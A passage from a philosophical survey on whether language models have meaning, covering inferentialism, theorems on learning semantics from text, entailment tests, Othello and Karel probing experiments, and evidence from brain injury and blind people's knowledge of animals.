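| The reader | If frogs evolved to croak something like "rain" before wet days, a listener could learn about the weather, but the croak would not be an English word |

They think the appeal to readers is the most promising, if someone can explain why it wouldn't also give meaning to marks made by the wind.

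The remaining possibility is that the model itself intends "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre. Lederman and Mahowald connect this with *interpretationism*, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if supposing so explains its behaviour well. A good explanation makes accurate predictions in many situations and is easy to use. Supposing that an apple wants to fall is a poor explanation, because we can predict far more from gravity. Now suppose someone tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history, and the model says that Lu reads French and holds office hours. We could in principle predict these answers from the model's weights, but it is far easier to suppose that the model believes what it was told. Even if it makes up that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can predict that it will say Lu's office is in Cambridge. If its answers about everything contradicted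 one another, the explanation would fail and interpretationists would say the model had no beliefs. Interpretationism, as described here, doesn't require consciousness, which Lederman and Mahowald doubt that models have.

They count the names that models invent as some evidence that models have intentions. They also have some sympathy for the simpler reply that most of what a model writes has borrowed meaning, while the names it invents have none.

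The example of Marion Starlight is weaker evidence than it appears. Saint-Just sat on the same committee as Robespierre and went to the guillotine on the same day, so he also fits much of the description. Nothing in the text shows that the model had chosen either man. It might have been adding one plausible clue after another, in which case it had no intention to refer to Robespierre and the name refers to nobody in particular. One could check by stopping the model after each sentence, asking many times who the person is, and seeing whether the answers agree from the start. The picture avoids this difficulty, since the thing named is on the page. But a model that writes "I will call the left-hand triangle Bip" has described the triangle in existing words, and the new name might get its reference from them. Lederman and Mahowald could answer that, on the standard theory, introducing a name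 through a description still takes an intention.

### Assertion as a commitment

Robert Brandom's *inferentialism* explains meaning through what a speaker becomes responsible for, rather than what the speaker has in mind. Suppose you tell a dinner guest that the soup contains no nuts. On Brandom's account, you have taken on a *commitment* to that claim and to what follows from it, such as that the soup won't set off the guest's nut allergy. You have also ruled out saying that it contains almonds. The guest may ask how you know. You are *entitled* to the claim if you made the soup yourself, but if you were guessing, you are committed to it without being entitled. You and the guest keep track of each other's commitments and entitlements, which Brandom calls *scorekeeping*. The meaning of a claim is its role in this practice, which consists of what would entitle someone to it, what it commits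 them to and what it excludes.

In Block's version of the inferential account, a thought's role depends on what the individual thinker tends to infer. In Brandom's, the rules belong to the community, so others can hold you to a consequence you never thought of. The inferences don't have to rely on formal logic. "This is an apple, so it is a fruit" is a good inference without the extra premise that all apples are fruit. Brandom follows Wilfrid Sellars in calling this *material inference*, and he regards logical words as tools for stating such inferences explicitly.

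Perception and action connect the practice to the world. If you see an almond in the soup, you can say so without inferring it from another claim, and the guest who accepts what you say can act on it by putting down the spoon. A parrot could learn to squawk "nuts" whenever it saw an almond, but it wouldn't be making a claim, because it wouldn't understand what followed from it.

In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Brandom distinguished three strengths of inferentialism:

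- *Weak inferentialism* holds that a word must have inferential connections if it is to express a concept, but may need something else as well.
- *Strong inferentialism* holds that these connections are enough, provided that they include the circumstances in which people properly use the word and the consequences of using it. Seeing and acting can therefore count.
- *Hyper-inferentialism* holds that inferences from claims to other claims are enough.

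Brandom himself defends the strong version.

In *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, Yuzuki Arai and Sho Tsugawa argue that text-only models may fit the hyper version of inferentialism and that models with access to images could fit the strong version. They observe that a language model picks up inferences from the way people use words, not from rules of logic programmed by engineers. Material inference is supposed to work this way too. They also show BERT linking "it" to "pig" in the sentence "That pig is grunting, so it must be happy." Brandom explains talk of reference through links between expressions, such as this one between a pronoun and an earlier phrase, and a model can form them without encountering the things the words refer to.

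The difference between the strong and hyper versions of inferentialism limits what Arai and Tsugawa can conclude, though they say it poses no problem for their analysis. The hyper version is plausible for "and" or "prime number", but on the strong version, mastering "red" includes being able to call things red when you see them. A text-only model would therefore fit a form of inferentialism that Brandom doesn't hold, at least for words like "red".

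For Brandom, a speaker must draw the right inferences and also be answerable for them. Arai and Tsugawa find a counterpart to this answerability in post-training. They argue that when raters prefer one answer to another, the community treats the preferred answer as correct and sanctions the other by penalising it. Models can even rate each other without people. Arai and Tsugawa acknowledge some tensions, including that Brandom's theory is about whole claims while a network computes with continuous numbers, and that it is unclear whether models distinguish asserting something from other uses of language.

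### Who answers for the claim

In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) uses Brandom to reach the opposite conclusion. A language model supplies *candidate moves*, and people decide whether to treat them as claims. Fenoglio argues that the exchange is one-sided because only the human receiver enforces standards of correctness, only people bear the consequences of a mistake, and an output has no standing until somebody takes it up. These conditions still hold for better models, though they become easier to forget.

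Fenoglio's view fits post-training better than Arai and Tsugawa's does, because post-training looks more like recalibrating an instrument than holding someone to their word. If your guest falls ill, you lose their trust and know which claim caused the loss. When a rater marks down an answer, the model's weights change, but the finished model may have no record of the answer or of what was wrong with it.

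But not all three conditions separate models from people. A cook's warning that nobody hears has no effect on the conversation either, so human speech also depends on uptake. And a chatbot can tell a user that their sum is wrong. Fenoglio would say that the correction counts only if the user accepts it, but people can ignore each other's corrections too. The argument therefore depends mostly on the second condition, that a model bears no consequences.

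Fenoglio insists that no test of a model's abilities could show that it undertakes commitments, because undertaking a commitment means being in a position where others can challenge you, sanction you and stop taking your word. But Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system such a position. A community that kept a record of a system's claims, asked it for reasons and trusted it less after each error would partly do so.

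### Keeping and retracting a commitment

Behaviour can show whether a model does what someone with commitments ought to do, even if it can't establish that the model has commitments. Suppose a chatbot tells a user that a cake recipe contains no nuts. To keep to this claim, the chatbot should later agree that nuts are no reason to keep the cake from a guest, and it should object if the user proposes to add ground almonds. If the user asks how it knows, it should point to something that supports the claim, such as the list of ingredients.

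Now the user points out that the recipe includes marzipan, which is made from almonds. To retract its claim, the chatbot has to give up whatever depended on it, including its advice about the guest. If it apologises but repeats the advice, it hasn't retracted the claim. It also shouldn't give way to every objection. One could compare its response to the fact about marzipan with its response to a user who simply insists, just as firmly, that flour contains nuts. A chatbot that yielded equally to both would be responding to pressure rather than reasons.

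It is also hard to say whose commitment it is. A chatbot can keep track of what it said earlier in a conversation, because those words are part of the text it works from. But as Hattiangadi and Schoubye emphasise, the same weights may produce the opposite claim in another conversation. Unless the system has some lasting memory, a retraction in one conversation has no effect on the others. The single conversation may then be the best candidate for the speaker, but it ends before anyone can hold it to much. The problem is worse for a base model, which will continue either part of a dialogue between a cook and a guest, with nothing to make one character's claims its own rather than the other's.

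Suppose a system with a lasting memory did all this reliably, and even contacted earlier users to correct its mistakes. Fenoglio could still say that only the company running it is answerable. But the company's responsibility doesn't by itself prevent the system from being responsible too. If an airline's chatbot promises a passenger a refund, the passenger will claim the money from the airline. The passenger would do the same if a desk clerk had made the promise, and nobody concludes from this that the clerk promised nothing. Unlike the chatbot, though, the clerk has a reputation and a job to lose. To be responsible, the system would also need something of its own at stake.

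On Brandom's account, failing these tests would not make a model's words meaningless. A label that reads "Contains nuts" undertakes no commitment itself, since the manufacturer answers for it. The label still has a definite meaning because the community has rules about what follows from those words. A model that can't be held to anything might likewise produce meaningful sentences without asserting them, and a user who repeated one to someone else would be the first to make the claim.

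## What prediction from text can and cannot recover

Language models are trained on sentences by people who more or less follow their community's rules about what can be inferred from its words, but training never gives the models the rules themselves. Some researchers have proved theorems about how much meaning a learner could work out from such sentences. Others have trained small models on artificial languages, where the researchers know exactly what every expression means and can check whether the model has learned it.

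### What a learner can get from assertions

Bender and Koller allowed that unit tests might help a model learn what programs do. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, asked how much a model could learn from such tests. A test may contain a line such as "assert x == 3", which states that two expressions have the same value at that point in the program. Programmers want their tests to pass, so most of these lines are true.

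The paper replaces assertions in real code with an *assertion oracle*, a more informative source that the learner can consult as often as it likes. The learner submits two expressions and a context (the text before and after them). The oracle returns 1 if the expressions have the same value in that context and 0 if they don't. If the oracle isn't enough for a learner, assertions in real code won't be enough either.

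The learner's task is to *emulate* the language's meaning. Write v(e | k) for the value of an expression e in a context k. A first program, μ, may consult the oracle and turns each expression into a representation μ(e). A second program, δ, may not consult it. Given two representations and a context, δ has to decide whether the two expressions have the same value there, so that

v(e | k) = v(e′ | k) if and only if δ(μ(e), μ(e′) | k) returns "yes".

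This must hold without exception, in every context and for every language the learner might be facing.

It is possible when an expression means the same wherever it occurs, a property the paper calls *strong transparency*. In a language of sums, for example, "2+6" always has the value 8. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and asks the oracle about each until one matches. The first match for both "2+6" and "5+3" is "8", so both get the same representation, the position of "8" in the list. δ then only has to check whether two positions are equal. The search always ends because every expression matches itself.

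The learner can now identify every equality in the language, but not which numbers the numerals stand for. Suppose each numeral stood for the negative of its usual value, so that "8" meant −8. Since −2 + −6 equals −5 + −3, "2+6" would still match "5+3", and the oracle would give the same answer to every question. Even complete emulation therefore recovers only the relations among expressions, which are the inferential side of meaning.

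Emulation can fail when an expression's value depends on its context. In "x = 2; x + 6", the value of "x" comes from an earlier statement. Merrill and colleagues constructed a family of languages in which variables make emulation impossible, though variables don't always do so. Each language has its own secret number M, which may be infinite. Each program in the language defines a function, leq(), that checks whether some written-out number n is less than M, and then prints either leq() or True.

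Suppose the learner's queries show that leq() and True have the same value when n is 10, 100 and 1,000. M could be infinite or it could be 1,001. The learner has to stop querying at some point, and a finite M just above the largest n it tried would have produced the same answers as an infinite one. The learner therefore builds the same representations in both cases and makes the same judgment about n = 1,001. That judgment is wrong in one of the two languages, because leq() is true at n = 1,001 if M is infinite and false if M is 1,001.

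The proof is sound, but it sets a demanding standard by leaving n unlimited. If n can't exceed a million, the learner can find M in about 20 questions by repeatedly halving the range, or establish that M is too large to matter. Running the programs would not help when n is unlimited, because each run also tests only one value of n. Someone with the access to outputs that Bender and Koller's imagined model lacks would therefore face the same limit. The theorem seems to concern what finite evidence can establish more than a difference between text and the world.

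Merrill and colleagues sketch a version in English, with sentences like "There is a number. Five is less than it." They don't claim to have proved anything about natural languages, but they expect natural languages to be harder than code, partly because a word like "that" can depend on something outside the text. But people's writing contains clues besides true equalities, such as their tendency to avoid repeating what they have just said.

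### Entailment in the probabilities of text

"I have two cats. I have a cat." sounds odd, although both sentences may be true. The philosopher Paul Grice explained such oddities by supposing that speakers try to be truthful and informative without saying more than necessary. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, proved that text by speakers who follow these principles strictly enough would contain all the entailments of their language.

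In this account, the meaning of a sentence is the set of possible situations in which it is true. If John could have up to three cats, "John has at least two cats" is true in the situations where he has two or three. A sentence x *entails* a sentence y if y is true in every situation in which x is true. A speaker who believes the situation is w produces a text z with probability proportional to exp(αI − c), where I is the information z gives a listener about w, c is the effort of saying z, such as its length, and α is a positive number that sets the weight of information relative to effort. A sentence that follows from what the speaker has already said adds no information.

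A language model's training text mixes speakers with many different beliefs. For such a mixture, x entails y if and only if

p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$).

The dollar sign marks the end of a text, so p(x$) is the probability that a text consists of x alone, and p(y$) is the probability that it consists of y alone. The probability that a text begins with x followed by y is p(xy), and the probability that it begins with y twice in a row is p(yy).

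The left side compares adding y after x with stopping after x. Stopping tells the listener nothing new, and neither does adding y if x entails y. In that case, the ratio depends only on how much effort it takes to say y. On the right side, the second y is always redundant, so that ratio depends only on that effort too. If x doesn't entail y, adding y can be informative, and the two sides will normally differ.

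Let x be "I have two cats" and y be "I have a cat", with these invented probabilities:

| Beginning of the text | Probability |
|---|---|
| I have two cats. (end) | 0.0004 |
| I have two cats. I have a cat. | 0.00002 |
| I have two cats. I have two cats. | 0.000016 |
| I have a cat. (end) | 0.001 |
| I have a cat. I have a cat. | 0.00005 |
| I have a cat. I have two cats. | 0.0003 |

The left side is 0.00002 / 0.0004, or 0.05, and the right side is 0.00005 / 0.001, also 0.05. So having two cats entails having a cat. To test the reverse, we exchange x and y. The left side becomes 0.0003 / 0.001, or 0.3, and the right side 0.000016 / 0.0004, or 0.04. These differ, so having a cat doesn't entail having two.

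A model that predicted this text perfectly would assign exactly these probabilities, and anyone could work out the entailments from them. This doesn't contradict the 2021 theorem, which allowed the learner only a finite number of answers, because exact probabilities for every text amount to unlimited evidence. The result supports the idea that a model can learn inferential relations from prediction. It doesn't show that the model would learn what "cat" refers to, since having two "cats" would still entail having one if everyone used the word for dogs.

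Merrill and colleagues also proved, more generally, that exact probabilities determine any relation between the meanings of sentences, as long as two candidate meanings that differ in that relation always lead to different probabilities for some text. But the proof doesn't provide a method for extracting the relation, or establish whether a computer could extract it.

Real models are far from this ideal. If we estimated the probabilities by counting, the test would need about 10 billion sentences, roughly what GPT-3 trained on, to work for four-word sentences. For ten-word sentences it would need about ten million times as many. A model can do better than counting because it generalises across similar sentences. In an artificial language with seven sentences and three possible situations, raw counts separated entailed pairs from other pairs less well than a simple model that predicts each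 sentence from the previous two. In natural language, though, the term p(yy) is a problem. People hardly ever write the same sentence twice in a row, so training barely penalises a model that badly misjudges how likely this is.

### The test on real models

Two years later, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the test on six families of models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2. They turned the equation into a score,

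log p(xy) − log p(x$) − log p(yy) + log p(y$),

which is zero when the two sides are equal. With the invented probabilities and natural logarithms, the score is 0 for the inference from two cats to a cat and about 2 for the reverse. In theory, then, entailed pairs should score near zero and unrelated pairs should score higher.

They used four large collections of sentence pairs, labeled for whether the first sentence entails the second. To avoid choosing a cut-off, they measured how often the score correctly ranks a randomly drawn entailed pair against a randomly drawn non-entailed pair. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

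On all four collections, the predicted order did worse than guessing. The opposite order, with higher scores for entailment, did better than guessing and better than a baseline that used only sentence length, though it still made many mistakes. The reversed test also worked better for models that predicted text more accurately. During one model's training, results on three of the collections rose sharply together after about a billion tokens. The theory did better on some narrower tests. The predicted order worked for pairs that depended on "and" or "or".

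The most likely reason for the reversal is that people are much more redundant than the theory assumes. Merrill and colleagues searched six kinds of text for sentences that followed logically from the five sentences before them. Such sentences made up between 0.24% of sentences in Wikipedia and 1.88% in a collection of news. On a cautious estimate, speakers who always avoided redundancy would produce at most one such sentence in about 22,000. Of the examples the researchers examined, 44% repeated an earlier statement and 36% summed up or drew a conclusion. For example, one restaurant reviewer complained at length about watery oysters, then wrote, "Fairly disappointed in the oysters."

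Repetition might help when a listener misses something, but a version of the test that allowed for this still gave reversed results. Merrill and colleagues think explanation is a more promising answer. Once a reader has the reasons, the conclusion takes less effort to follow, so a writer may state it even though it adds nothing. They offer this as a first sketch, and it doesn't yet predict the difference between "and" and "or". They also acknowledge that the models might be systematically misjudging the probabilities.

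The result is good evidence that models' probabilities carry some information about entailment. It is weaker evidence that models have learned to recognise entailment itself, because the successful direction came from the data rather than from the theory. An entailed sentence also often reuses words from the sentence that entails it, and language models tend to repeat words they have just processed, so repetition could explain the result even after controlling for length.

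### A board decoded from lists of moves

A model's output probabilities show only what it predicts. To learn what it represents internally, some researchers examine small models whose training text comes from a process the researchers fully understand. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite the best-known case, a network trained on moves in the board game Othello.

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can change many squares, so a list of moves such as "E3, D3, C5" doesn't directly show which colour is on each square. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT model on 20 million such lists, generated by a program that made random legal moves.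 The model's vocabulary had 60 items, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. It received no rules and no picture of the board.

The trained model's top choice was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check that it wasn't recalling games from its training data, Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. On games with that opening, the new copy's error rate was 0.02%.

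They then trained probes to read the state of each square from the model's internal numbers. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong. Probes that were small neural networks got as few as 1.7% wrong, compared with about 26% when they read a network with random weights.

A probe might find information that the model never uses, so they also adjusted the model's internal numbers until the probe showed one disc as the other colour, then let the model continue. Judged by the altered board, its predicted moves contained 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.68 if the change had had no effect. The average was even lower, 0.06 compared with 2.59, for positions that no legal game could reach and that therefore can't have appeared in training.

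In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) explained why the linear probes had failed. The model records each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Black discs are "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so a fixed weighted sum that detects black on one turn detects white on the next. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly. The researchers could change a disc's owner just by adding a list of numbers to the model's internal state, which left 0.10 errors on average.

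They also found that the model doesn't rely only on its internal representation of the board. From about the middle of the game, it sometimes identified the legal moves at a stage of processing before the whole board could be read from its internal state, and it did so increasingly often as the game went on. Simpler clues may be enough when few squares are empty. But altering the internal board still changed the model's moves in these late positions, so it was using both the board and the simpler clues.

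Later work suggests that the result isn't limited to one network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the experiment with several newer and larger language models, some already trained on ordinary text, and used new probing methods. The models developed very similar representations of the board.

These experiments show that next-word prediction can produce more than a list of which items tend to follow which. The model recovered a hidden structure that explains its training text, and it uses that structure to determine what each move permits and rules out. This is a substantial inferential ability, even if the inferences concern only a game.

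The Othello experiments show less about reference. Suppose we exchange the letter and the number in every square's name, so that C5 becomes E3 and D6 becomes F4. The starting position is symmetrical, so every legal game remains legal, and no one could tell from the lists of moves which of the two squares "C5" names. Players settle that by convention. It is also unclear what a physical referent would be, because nobody played the 20 million games on a board. If the model's state is about anything, it is about the position in an abstract game, and the rules define that game entirely through relations among moves.

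### Whether the probe did the work

As with the place names, a probe can supply knowledge that the model lacks. If an Othello model stored only the list of moves, a sufficiently powerful probe could learn the rules and reconstruct the board. Comparing the model with a random network helps rule this out, and altering the board helps more. Jin and Rinard (2023) devised another check in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*.

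Jin and Rinard's programs steer a robot called Karel around a grid of 64 squares with obstacles. The five instructions move the robot forward, turn it left or right, and make it put down or pick up a marker. Each of the 500,000 training texts described five starting grids and the grids that resulted, followed by a random program that produced those results. They trained a model with 350 million weights to predict the next item in these texts. Given five new pairs of grids, the model wrote a program that worked for all five 92.4% of the time.

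The training text never described what happened between the start and the end of a program. Jin and Rinard trained probes to predict, after each instruction the model wrote, the robot's position relative to its starting point, the direction it would face and whether an obstacle would be in front of it. The probes became more accurate in the second half of the model's training, as the model got better at writing correct programs.

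To test whether the probes themselves were interpreting the programs, Jin and Rinard changed the meanings of the instructions after the model had finished. In one version, "turn left" and "turn right" swapped meanings. In the other, all five instructions got new meanings; "turn right", for example, moved the robot forward. They worked out where the robot would go under the new meanings and trained new probes to predict this from the same internal numbers. If those numbers held only a record of the instructions, a probe should learn the new meanings as easily as the old ones. The table gives the probes' average accuracy in predicting the robot's current situation.

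| Type of probe | Real meanings | Left and right exchanged | All instructions reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One-layer network | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two-layer network | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Every probe did worse with the altered meanings, so the model's internal numbers must contain some information about what the instructions do. Exchanging left and right gives the smaller drop but is perhaps the fairer comparison, since it turns each path into its mirror image and shouldn't make the task harder. We can't tell from the table how much of the remaining accuracy is computed by the probe itself, because a probe could get the mirror-image answer by converting the real one.

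An older control, from John Hewitt and Percy Liang, gives the probe random answers to learn. This detects a probe that merely memorises, but it would miss one that had learned to run programs. Such a probe would fail on the random answers because no rule connects them to the programs.

Jin and Rinard also suggest that the model represents what it is going to write before writing it, which would be relevant to whether models have intentions. Their evidence is thin. The best probe predicted the robot's situation two instructions ahead with 77.3% accuracy, while assuming that nothing would change was 75.6% accurate. The probe did worse than that assumption when predicting one instruction ahead.

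The experiment counts against Bender and Koller's claim that developers would have to equip a learner to interpret unit tests, because this model learned to use the grids without being told that they were inputs and outputs. The experiment doesn't affect their main example, because the model in that example had no inputs or outputs to learn from.

The robot's world also makes reference unusually easy. A program's meaning is the change it makes to a grid, and the training texts included the grids, square by square. The texts therefore contained the things the instructions were about, whereas text about dogs never contains the dogs themselves.

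### From small languages to large models

In Othello, the list of moves completely determines the board, so a model can predict well without representing any uncertainty about the board. Ordinary text describes situations only partially and often wrongly. Two people can write the same sentence about different kitchens, and a reader can't tell which cupboard holds the cups unless somebody mentions it. The artificial texts also contain no lies or mistakes, and Jin and Rinard's programs have no loops or variables, the kind of feature that caused difficulty in the 2021 theorem. Success in these settings shows that prediction can lead a network to represent the situation behind a text. Finding out how often it does so in English requires looking inside models trained on English.

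Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, bring together much of what researchers have found there. They take understanding to consist in grasping connections, and sort the findings into three kinds:

- *Conceptual understanding* connects the many ways in which one thing can appear. In one model, researchers found a feature for eyes that responds to descriptions in several languages, to the punctuation marks that stand for eyes in typed faces, and to lines of code that draw them.
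- *State-of-the-world understanding* connects concepts into facts, such as that Michael Jordan played basketball, or keeps track of a changing situation, as the Othello model does.
- *Principled understanding* replaces many separate facts with a rule that generates them.

Their main example of the third kind is a small network that learned to add on a circle of 113 numbers, like hours on a clock. For example, 55 + 71 is 13, because 126 is 13 more than 113. At first the network memorised its training examples and failed on others, but after about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get nearly all the others right. Researchers found that it represented each number as an angle and added the angles, so that sums larger than 113 wrapped round automatically. It did this on five circles at once, with the numbers spaced differently on each, since only the correct answer fits all five well.

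It is hard to call this memorisation, but even a perfect grasp of the rule doesn't determine what the symbols stand for. Replacing every number with its negative would leave the whole table correct, as it would in the language of sums. Only a use outside the table, such as counting things, would settle which symbol means 1.

To explain how a model's internal features could be correct or mistaken, Beckmann and Queloz use Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument that training gives internal states functions. Beckmann and Queloz's three kinds of understanding describe how well a model's knowledge is connected, so their account still needs a theory like this to explain what the knowledge is about.

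They also warn that large models rarely rely on one method. To add 36 and 59, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 combines an estimate of about 92 with a separate calculation that the answer ends in 95. Other research found a mechanism that checks whether an argument is logically valid, but mechanisms that respond to the argument's content can outweigh it. For example, a model is less likely to accept a valid argument about apples if its premises are absurd than if they are sensible. So even for inference, a model may contain the right procedure but use another to answer, and a correct answer doesn't show which one it used.

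To separate these methods, researchers removed the weights that matter for only a few inputs and kept the weights that many inputs share. The model became much worse at reciting text and at answering factual questions from memory, but its logical reasoning remained largely intact.

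## What brain injury and blindness show about word meaning

Strokes, tumours and dementia sometimes damage one ability with words and spare another. These cases help show whether relating words to words and applying words to things, which Marconi calls inferential and referential competence, are separate abilities in people. Researchers cannot remove selected connections from a person's brain to see which abilities survive, as they did with a language model's weights. People born blind provide a different kind of evidence, because they learn words such as "red" and "sparkle" without sight, the sense these words seem to depend on.

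### Patients who can define but not name, and the reverse

Marconi, Manenti and colleagues (2012) collected reports of patients with each kind of impairment in *The neural substrates of inferential and referential semantic processing*. They count naming a picture and choosing the picture that goes with a word as referential tasks, and tasks that involve only words, such as finding the word that fits a definition, as inferential. The table gives scores for three patients whom other researchers tested.

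| Patient | Naming things by sight | Matching a word to a picture | Relating words to words |
|---|---|---|---|
| JB | 45.5% | 70% when the pictures were similar, 100% when they were not | 100% |
| ORL | 95–100% | 66%, with four pictures to choose from | 12% on word association |
| A patient with Alzheimer's disease | 100% | 98% | 67% and 79% on two tests of naming from definitions |

JB had optic aphasia. People with this condition have trouble naming what they see, but they can show with a gesture what an object is for, and can name it when they touch or hear it. Their words are therefore still connected to things. The damage seems to have blocked the route from sight to words.

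The reverse pattern is much rarer. Researchers have explained it by a direct route from the sight of an object to its name, which bypasses the rest of what the person knows. Someone who relied on that route alone would be like Brandom's parrot, which squawks "nuts" at the right moment without grasping what follows from it. If such patients exist, there must be more to meaning than the ability to name things. ORL is not a clean example, though, because she also scored only 48% when matching pictures with other pictures. That task involves no words, so she may have lost knowledge about the things themselves.

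Brain injury can also impair one part of referential competence and spare another. A patient called KR had great difficulty naming animals but always picked the right picture when given a word. Another patient, DT, could name nine out of ten pictures shown one at a time, but when he was asked to point to one of two pictures, he named both and pointed at random. Marconi concluded that naming a thing and applying a word that someone else supplies are different abilities.

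Of these patients, JB is the most like a text-only model, with perfect scores on words and poor ones on pictures. The case suggests that inferential competence can survive when part of referential competence fails, so it makes sense to credit a system with inferential competence but not referential competence. But JB had learned the words with working eyes, so the case doesn't show that anyone could acquire the same competence without perceiving anything.

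### Brain activity in the two kinds of task

Marconi and colleagues then looked for the same division in healthy people. They scanned 23 right-handed Italian speakers with functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. In the referential tasks, participants named a picture or chose which of three pictures went with a word. In the inferential tasks, they named the thing that fitted a written definition or chose which of three words was most closely related to a fourth. For comparison, they also looked at a cross.

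All four tasks activated a large shared network in both halves of the brain. The inferential tasks produced more activity than the referential ones mainly in the left temporal lobe, in areas long associated with language. A search of the whole brain found no area that was significantly more active in the referential tasks. The researchers also tested the right fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, which they had picked in advance because earlier studies linked it to pictures and other nonverbal material. Activity there was significantly higher in the referential tasks, at about twice the level in the inferential ones.

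The shared network is the best supported of these results. The differences are harder to interpret because the referential tasks included pictures and the inferential ones involved more reading. A region chosen for its response to pictures would probably be more active in picture tasks even if it had nothing to do with reference. Marconi and colleagues also found activity in visual areas during the word-only tasks, and took it as a sign that people draw on visual knowledge even without pictures. Some of that activity may have come from reading, since the words were shown on a screen and the comparison was with viewing a cross.

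Calzavarini's critical review *Inferential and referential lexical semantic competence* (2017) describes the patient and imaging evidence as consistent with two functionally independent systems in at least partly different regions of the brain, though the evidence may also be consistent with other arrangements. In the book chapter *Inferential and Referential Lexical Competence* (2019), Calzavarini argues that each system consists of several connected sub-systems. KR and DT illustrate this for referential competence. The two competences may therefore be convenient names for two groups of smaller abilities.

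When people define words, they use much of the same brain network as when they name pictures, and some of what they know about the words may have come from perception. A language model that defines words equally well must have learned to do so from text alone, so its success doesn't show that it defines them the way people do.

### What people born blind know about animals

People born blind never had the visual experience that JB could draw on, so studies of them bear more directly on the question of learning. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested 20 people born blind and 20 sighted people of similar age and education. Participants read the names of animals in Braille or print and ranked them by size and by height. They also sorted 30 animals into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. Another 35 sighted people did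 some of the tasks online.

On average, the blind and sighted groups put the animals in nearly the same order. Fifteen of the 20 blind participants and 19 of the 20 sighted ones judged elephants bigger than rhinos. But individual blind people varied more. Their agreement with the online group's order was 50% for size and 30% for height, compared with 81% and 62% for the sighted people tested in person. Only the sighted consistently judged giraffes taller than elephants.

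Kim and colleagues compared the sortings by recording how often each group put each pair of animals in the same pile, then correlating the two sets of results. They also asked the sighted participants to describe their piles, and measured how many different words they used and how much they agreed on them.

| Property | Correlation between blind and sighted groups | Consistency of sighted people's descriptions |
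|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

A correlation of 1 means a perfect match, and a consistency score of 1 means that everyone used the same word. Colour was by far the easiest property to describe, since sighted people simply wrote "white" or "black and white". Blind people did worst on colour, though they should have done best on it if they learned about animals mainly by remembering such descriptions. Sighted people grouped polar bears, sheep and swans together as white animals, while the blind group's sortings showed no such clusters.

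Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from the kind of animal it is. Their mistakes fit this account well. When asked whether various animals have skin, scales, feathers or fur, 30% of blind participants said elephants have fur and 50% said hippos do, as one might infer from their being land mammals. Nearly all sighted participants chose skin. Blind participants were no more likely than sighted ones to say that a bird has fur. Asked which of a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich has the most different shape, 65% of sighted people chose the parrot, while 63% of blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Blind participants were sometimes more accurate than sighted ones. More than half of them said correctly that sharks have scales, while most sighted people said skin; the scales are too fine to see easily.

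### Inference or description

Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan objected in *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge* that language could supply much of this knowledge more directly. They used word2vec-type embeddings to measure, for example, whether "shark" was closer to "skin" or to "feathers". The distances between animals correlated with how both blind and sighted people sorted them. They matched shape much better than colour, as the blind participants' answers had. The embeddings also contained information about which animals are related, so even someone who infers an animal's appearance from its kind could have learned the kinds from patterns in language.

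Kim and colleagues agreed in their reply, *Inference is key to learning appearance from language*, that language is probably a major source. But they pointed out that the blind and sighted groups agreed with each other more than either did with the embeddings, and that the embeddings led to mistakes people never make, such as giving goldfish feathers. They think people learn from language that a flamingo is a bird and that birds have feathers, and infer that flamingos have feathers. On this view, people don't need to track how often "flamingo" appears in the same contexts as "feathers".

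Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, questioned a different step in the argument, since a colour may be easy to describe and still go unmentioned. They searched 750 million words of film and television subtitles for mentions of the 30 animals with a colour. For 23 of them, the colour mentioned most often was not the animal's usual one, as in "white elephant". Only a quarter of all mentions gave the usual colour. People rarely mention what their listeners already know, so a blind person who learned from descriptions would have poor evidence about colour in particular.

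This undermines the argument based on how easy colours are to describe, but the mistaken belief that hippos have fur is still good evidence of inference. Ostarek and colleagues also call the inference account circular, because people have to learn about kinds from language as well. This objection seems less serious, since someone can be told that a hippo is a land mammal and then wrongly infer that it has fur. It does mean that inference can't replace learning from language, as Kim and colleagues accept in their reply.

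A base model's training text probably has some of the same gaps, although encyclopedias and children's books do state that elephants are grey. The contrast with people is less clear than it appears in the dispute. The 2019 embeddings had no means of reasoning from a kind to its properties, so their mistake about goldfish is weak evidence about current models. Small networks trained to predict have learned rules and tracked hidden situations, so a system can both predict and infer. Kim and colleagues themselves expected models to learn appearance better if they inferred an object's properties from its kind.

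### Colour without sight

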